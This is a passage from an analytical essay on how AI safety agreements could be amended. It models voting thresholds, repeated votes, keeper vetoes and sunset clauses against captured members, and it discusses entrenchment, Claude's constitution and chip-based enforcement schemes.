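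Levinson and Sachs mainly argue that incumbents can entrench themselves without changing the formal rules. Franklin Roosevelt's Social Security program, for example, created enough defenders to protect itself, even though he did not make it legally hard to repeal. The last column below is an inference about how their three routes to entrenchment apply to AI.

| Route | Example from Levinson and Sachs | Possible counterpart in a safety agreement |
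|---|---|---|
| Strengthen allies or weaken opponents | Wisconsin's 2011 limits on public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats | Giving friendly developers earlier access to a new verifier |
| Change who belongs | Admitting new states to the Union | Admitting new parties that will vote with the incumbents |
| Move the decision elsewhere | Delegating climate rules to a sympathetic agency | Letting a friendly committee redefine "harm" |

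Levinson and Sachs doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between this kind of entrenchment and ordinary politics. An agreement therefore could not ban such entrenchment in general, but it could treat specific steps as amendments, such as admitting a party or delegating a definition. Written limits also work only while powerful parties respect them. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) treats their willingness to do so as a puzzle.

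### Existing proposals for amending AI rules

Anthropic can revise its constitution for Claude whenever it likes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends the model to have, and the company uses the text in training. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, but complains that it does not specify who has to approve changes. He would like Anthropic to promise to consult Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to announce publicly when it overrides either of them. This would expose a bad change, but Anthropic could still make it.

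Proposals for machine-enforced rules usually rely on digital signatures. In *Governable AI* (2025), the enforcement module loads new rules only if they have a valid signature, and the designers can require a set number of authorized people to sign. A signature shows who approved the text and that nobody altered it afterward, but not that the signers acted freely or understood what they signed.

The most detailed scheme is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. Its basic version works as follows:

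1. A small group of major states or blocs acts as approvers, and all of them must sign any new set of rules.
2. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and the chip then locks down. This keeps anyone from continuing to run an outdated version.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the current ones.

The extension prevents one approver from shutting down everyone's chips, but it creates other problems. If there are only three approvers, two can refuse to extend and make demands on the third. If a single signature is enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Proposed remedies include chips that report which rules they are running and signing hardware that blocks approval of two conflicting versions. Requiring unanimity also means that the approver most willing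 to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

Several proposals make minor changes easier than major ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests requiring a supermajority to update the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a setting within an agreed range. The draft treaty on superintelligence lets a technical body change definitions and methods, subject to an executive council's veto, but reserves changes of purpose and governance for the council. Under Ghoroghi's proposal, changing a protected rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party it binds, and a human's approval, while changing an ordinary rule requires only the recorded consent of those it binds. He says that existing frameworks can represent such levels but don't explain which rules belong at each level. The boundary between levels matters because someone who can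 redefine "pathogen" may be able to get around a rule against making pathogens without changing the rule itself.

### Nine votes, three of them captured

A small model, with numbers assumed for illustration, shows how much a voting threshold can achieve. An attacker controls three of the nine members of an amending body, and these three support a harmful change and oppose a needed correction. Each of the other six decides independently, with a 0.1 probability of being misled into backing the harmful change and a 0.8 probability of backing the correction.

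The chance that at least *m* of the six honest members vote yes, when each does so with probability *p*, is:

P = Σ C(6, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁶⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to 6

C(6, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of six. If an amendment needs five votes, a harmful change needs only two from honest members, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 11.4%. A correction needs all five from honest members. The last two columns show the probabilities if an amendment has to pass two independent votes, which squares each one.

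| Votes needed | Harm passes | Correction passes | Harm passes twice | Correction passes twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4% | 65.5% | 1.3% | 43% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.2% | 0.03% | 6.9% |
| 7 | 0.13% | 0 | 0.0002% | 0 |

If seven members must approve a change, the three captured members can block any amendment. In this example, holding a second round of voting works better than raising the threshold by one. Two rounds with a threshold of five let through fewer harmful amendments and more corrections than one round with a threshold of six. Two rounds at six likewise beat one at seven.

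The advantage depends on the second vote being a fresh judgment. If members repeat their first vote, the second only adds delay. If there is a 50% chance that they all repeat it, and they otherwise judge afresh, the five-vote rule lets through 6.4% of harmful changes and 54% of corrections. New members, new evidence or different advisers would make the votes more independent. AI advisers might not, because models from the same family share biases, as *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns. Two committees that relied on the same company's models could make the same mistake.

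Members can also make the same mistake in a single vote. If one misleading report has a 10% chance of fooling all six honest members at once, the harmful change passes 10% of the time whether it needs five votes or nine. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an 11.4% chance of success, six independent attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success, so a rule needs some limit on resubmitting rejected proposals.

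A larger body does better if its members' errors are independent. With 51 members, 17 of them captured, and the same probabilities as before, a simple majority approves 0.5% of harmful changes and 77% of corrections.

Beltoft and colleagues simulated a body of about this size. Developers held 25 of its 50 seats, and citizens drawn by lottery from a pool of 1,000 held the rest. Honest members judged proposals correctly 85% of the time. A proposal needed half the votes to pass. The process counted as robust if, in at least 95% of runs, no more than a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful. When malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions, the process stayed robust until more than 55% of citizens were malicious.

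That result depends heavily on the assumption that every developer was honest. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, nearly everything in the constitution was harmful in a typical run. A safety agreement could not rely on developers being honest, since they may profit most from a looser rule.

The simulation is more useful for understanding the effects of workload. The committee could handle only 20 items a round, so even with no attackers, 77% of harmless proposals made it into the document. Attackers who flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement brought the average down to 40%. An attacker may be able to block a correction without winning any votes, by keeping the members too busy to consider it.

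### A sample rule

The following rule is for an agreement with 12 parties and combines the devices from earlier sections. It is inferred from the corporate record and the proposals above. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are starting points for debate.

| Device | Clause |
|---|---|
| Overlapping terms | The amending body has nine members with three-year terms, one of which ends every four months. A named substitute fills any vacancy at once. |
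| Coalition cap | Parties under common control, or with an agreement about votes, may appoint at most two members between them. Secret agreements are void. |
| Thresholds | Five votes can tighten the specification. Loosening it takes six votes, then six again at least four months later. A rejected loosening cannot return for a year without new evidence. |
| Delay | A tightening takes effect after seven days, and a loosening 30 days after the second vote. |
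| Keeper | Any three of five independent keepers can veto a loosening during those 30 days. They cannot propose or adopt anything. |
| Sunset | A tightening lapses after a year unless five members renew it, and five can repeal it sooner. It becomes permanent if it passes the two votes required for a loosening. |
| Failsafe | Ten of the 12 parties can override a veto, replace keepers, admit new parties or change any part of this rule. |

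Because the terms overlap, someone who starts with no allies and wins every new appointment would need 20 to 24 months to fill six seats, and at least one seat comes up for appointment between the two votes on loosening a rule. A gap of a year or two between votes would protect better against bribery but also keep a needlessly strict rule in force for longer.

The coalition cap limits appointments, so it applies before anyone votes, and a declared alliance can never have the four members needed to block a loosening alone. The cap does not prevent bribery, which is partly why the keeper exists: an attacker would also have to win over a second group, whom the parties did not appoint. The 30 days give the keeper and the public time to work out what the new text would permit.

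The sunset applies only to tightenings, because if the whole specification could lapse, anyone able to block its renewal could end it. The sunset also answers Rappaport and McGinnis's objection, since five members can undo a tightening that five members passed. If a renewal narrowly fails, the members can pass the same tightening again the next day.

The failsafe prevents the rule's keepers from controlling it permanently. Its terms should be public, unlike those of Anthropic's trust agreement, which outsiders could only guess at.

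The rule also needs a test for what counts as tightening. One test is whether the old text also permitted every action the new text permits. For a mathematical specification, software could try to prove this, which no company can do with its charter. Any amendment without such a proof would count as a loosening. The same test could cover the verifier. A security patch that only makes the verifier reject more would then need five votes.

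The comparison should cover only what a system may do, not what it must do. Dalrymple and colleagues' DNA machine, for example, must make useful sequences as well as refuse dangerous ones. If scientists discover that a sequence on the useful list can cause a pandemic, banning it also removes the requirement to make it. Under a strict logical comparison, the ban would not count as a pure tightening, so it would take months.

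### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

The main argument for different thresholds is that the two mistakes do different amounts of damage. A mistaken tightening costs people the use of some AI systems, usually for a year at most, whereas a mistaken loosening could cause harm that nobody can reverse. The model makes this more exact. Suppose harmful changes and needed corrections come up equally often, and ignore the cost of delay. The best option in the earlier table then depends on how much worse it is to pass a harmful change than to miss a correction:

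| Damage from a harmful change, relative to a missed correction | Best option |
|---|---|
| Less than about 2 times | One vote, five needed |
| About 2 to 28 times | Two votes, five needed |
| About 28 to 275 times | Two votes, six needed |
| More than about 275 times | Two votes, seven needed, which blocks everything |

The sample rule's thresholds therefore make sense only if a wrong loosening is at least 28 times as bad as a missed one, and a wrong tightening is less than about twice as bad as a missed one. If a loosening could lead to a catastrophe, the ratio might well exceed 275. According to the table, the best choice would then be never to loosen anything, which would leave every needlessly strict clause in place forever. Adding a keeper is a less drastic way to reduce the risk.

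The case against different thresholds is that incumbents can use safety rules to shut out rivals. Suppose a leading developer has already spent $300 million on a test that its systems pass. It proposes requiring every large system to pass the same test, knowing that two smaller competitors cannot afford it. The proposal only tightens the rules, so it needs just five votes. If the developer has three allies and can mislead the others as in the model, it has an 11.4% chance of success. States could do the same to each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a controlling coalition might slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses.

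The same work considers the opposite ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Chip owners would then never have to fear abusive new rules. But the parties could not add a restriction when they discovered a new danger, or force anyone to repair a security flaw. This ratchet might suit an agreement made after a major accident, because the parties could begin by banning nearly all large computations and then add exceptions.

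If a specification is easy to tighten, it could also become steadily stricter, as people add a clause after each alarm and rarely remove one. Parties that found the result intolerable might quit, which could be more dangerous than a slightly looser rule.

Given these objections, a lower threshold for permanent tightening looks like a mistake. The objections have less force against temporary tightening, because an incumbent would have to win the vote again every year, with three new appointments in between. The parties could also guarantee some uses that no tightening can remove, like the baseline proposed for chips, which would always allow small-scale computation. A clause requiring rules to treat all parties equally would help too, but it is hard to write in a form that software can check, so people would have to judge each complaint.

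### Three tests of the sample rule

If an outside company buys two of the developers that are parties to the agreement, the cap treats them as one, so the buyer can appoint two members. To loosen the specification, it needs four of the other seven members to agree in two separate votes. If each of them has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing in each vote, the buyer's chance of success is less than one in 100,000, even before the keeper acts. If the buyer secretly wins over a third member, that chance rises to about one in 4,000.

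The buyer would do better to propose a stricter rule that hurts its rivals. With two members of its own and three votes needed from the other seven, it would succeed 2.6% of the time, and it could try every month. It could also try to add friendly parties, which requires the consent of ten existing ones, or persuade a legislature to impose a change by law, which no voting rule can prevent.

If an attacker wins over three of the five keepers, those three can veto every loosening of the rules, but they cannot loosen anything themselves or stop a tightening. The likely beneficiary is an incumbent that wants to keep a strict rule because it holds back competitors. Ten of the 12 parties can override the veto and replace the keepers. However, if the attacker also has an independent 20% chance of winning over each party, there is a 44% chance that it wins over at least three, enough to block the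 override. Requiring only nine parties would reduce that chance to 21%, but would also make it easier to remove honest keepers.

The captured keepers might instead stay silent while the attacker tries to loosen the rule. Only the two votes would then protect the specification, and in the model the attacker has a 0.03% chance of winning both with three captured members.

If the specification overlooks a danger, five members can amend it to cover the danger within about a week. With nobody captured, each vote has a 98% chance of success. With three members captured, the chance falls to 65.5%, but the others can try again immediately, which gives them a 96% chance of succeeding within three independent attempts. Members should be able to move an urgent proposal to tighten the specification to the front of the queue, in case an attacker has filled it with other business.

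The rule works much less well when the text is too strict. If the text blocks a safe and valuable medical use, for example, correcting it takes at least five months. The correction has an 84% chance of passing both votes if no members are captured, but only a 6.9% chance if three are, in which case the parties would probably have to use the failsafe.

The hardest fault to fix is a clause that is too loose in some cases and too strict in others, such as a measure of harm that misses some dangers and exaggerates others. Replacing it counts as a loosening. The members can suspend the affected systems with five votes while they wait, but everyone who depends on those systems would press the members to approve the replacement quickly, and an attacker could write a harmful exception into it.
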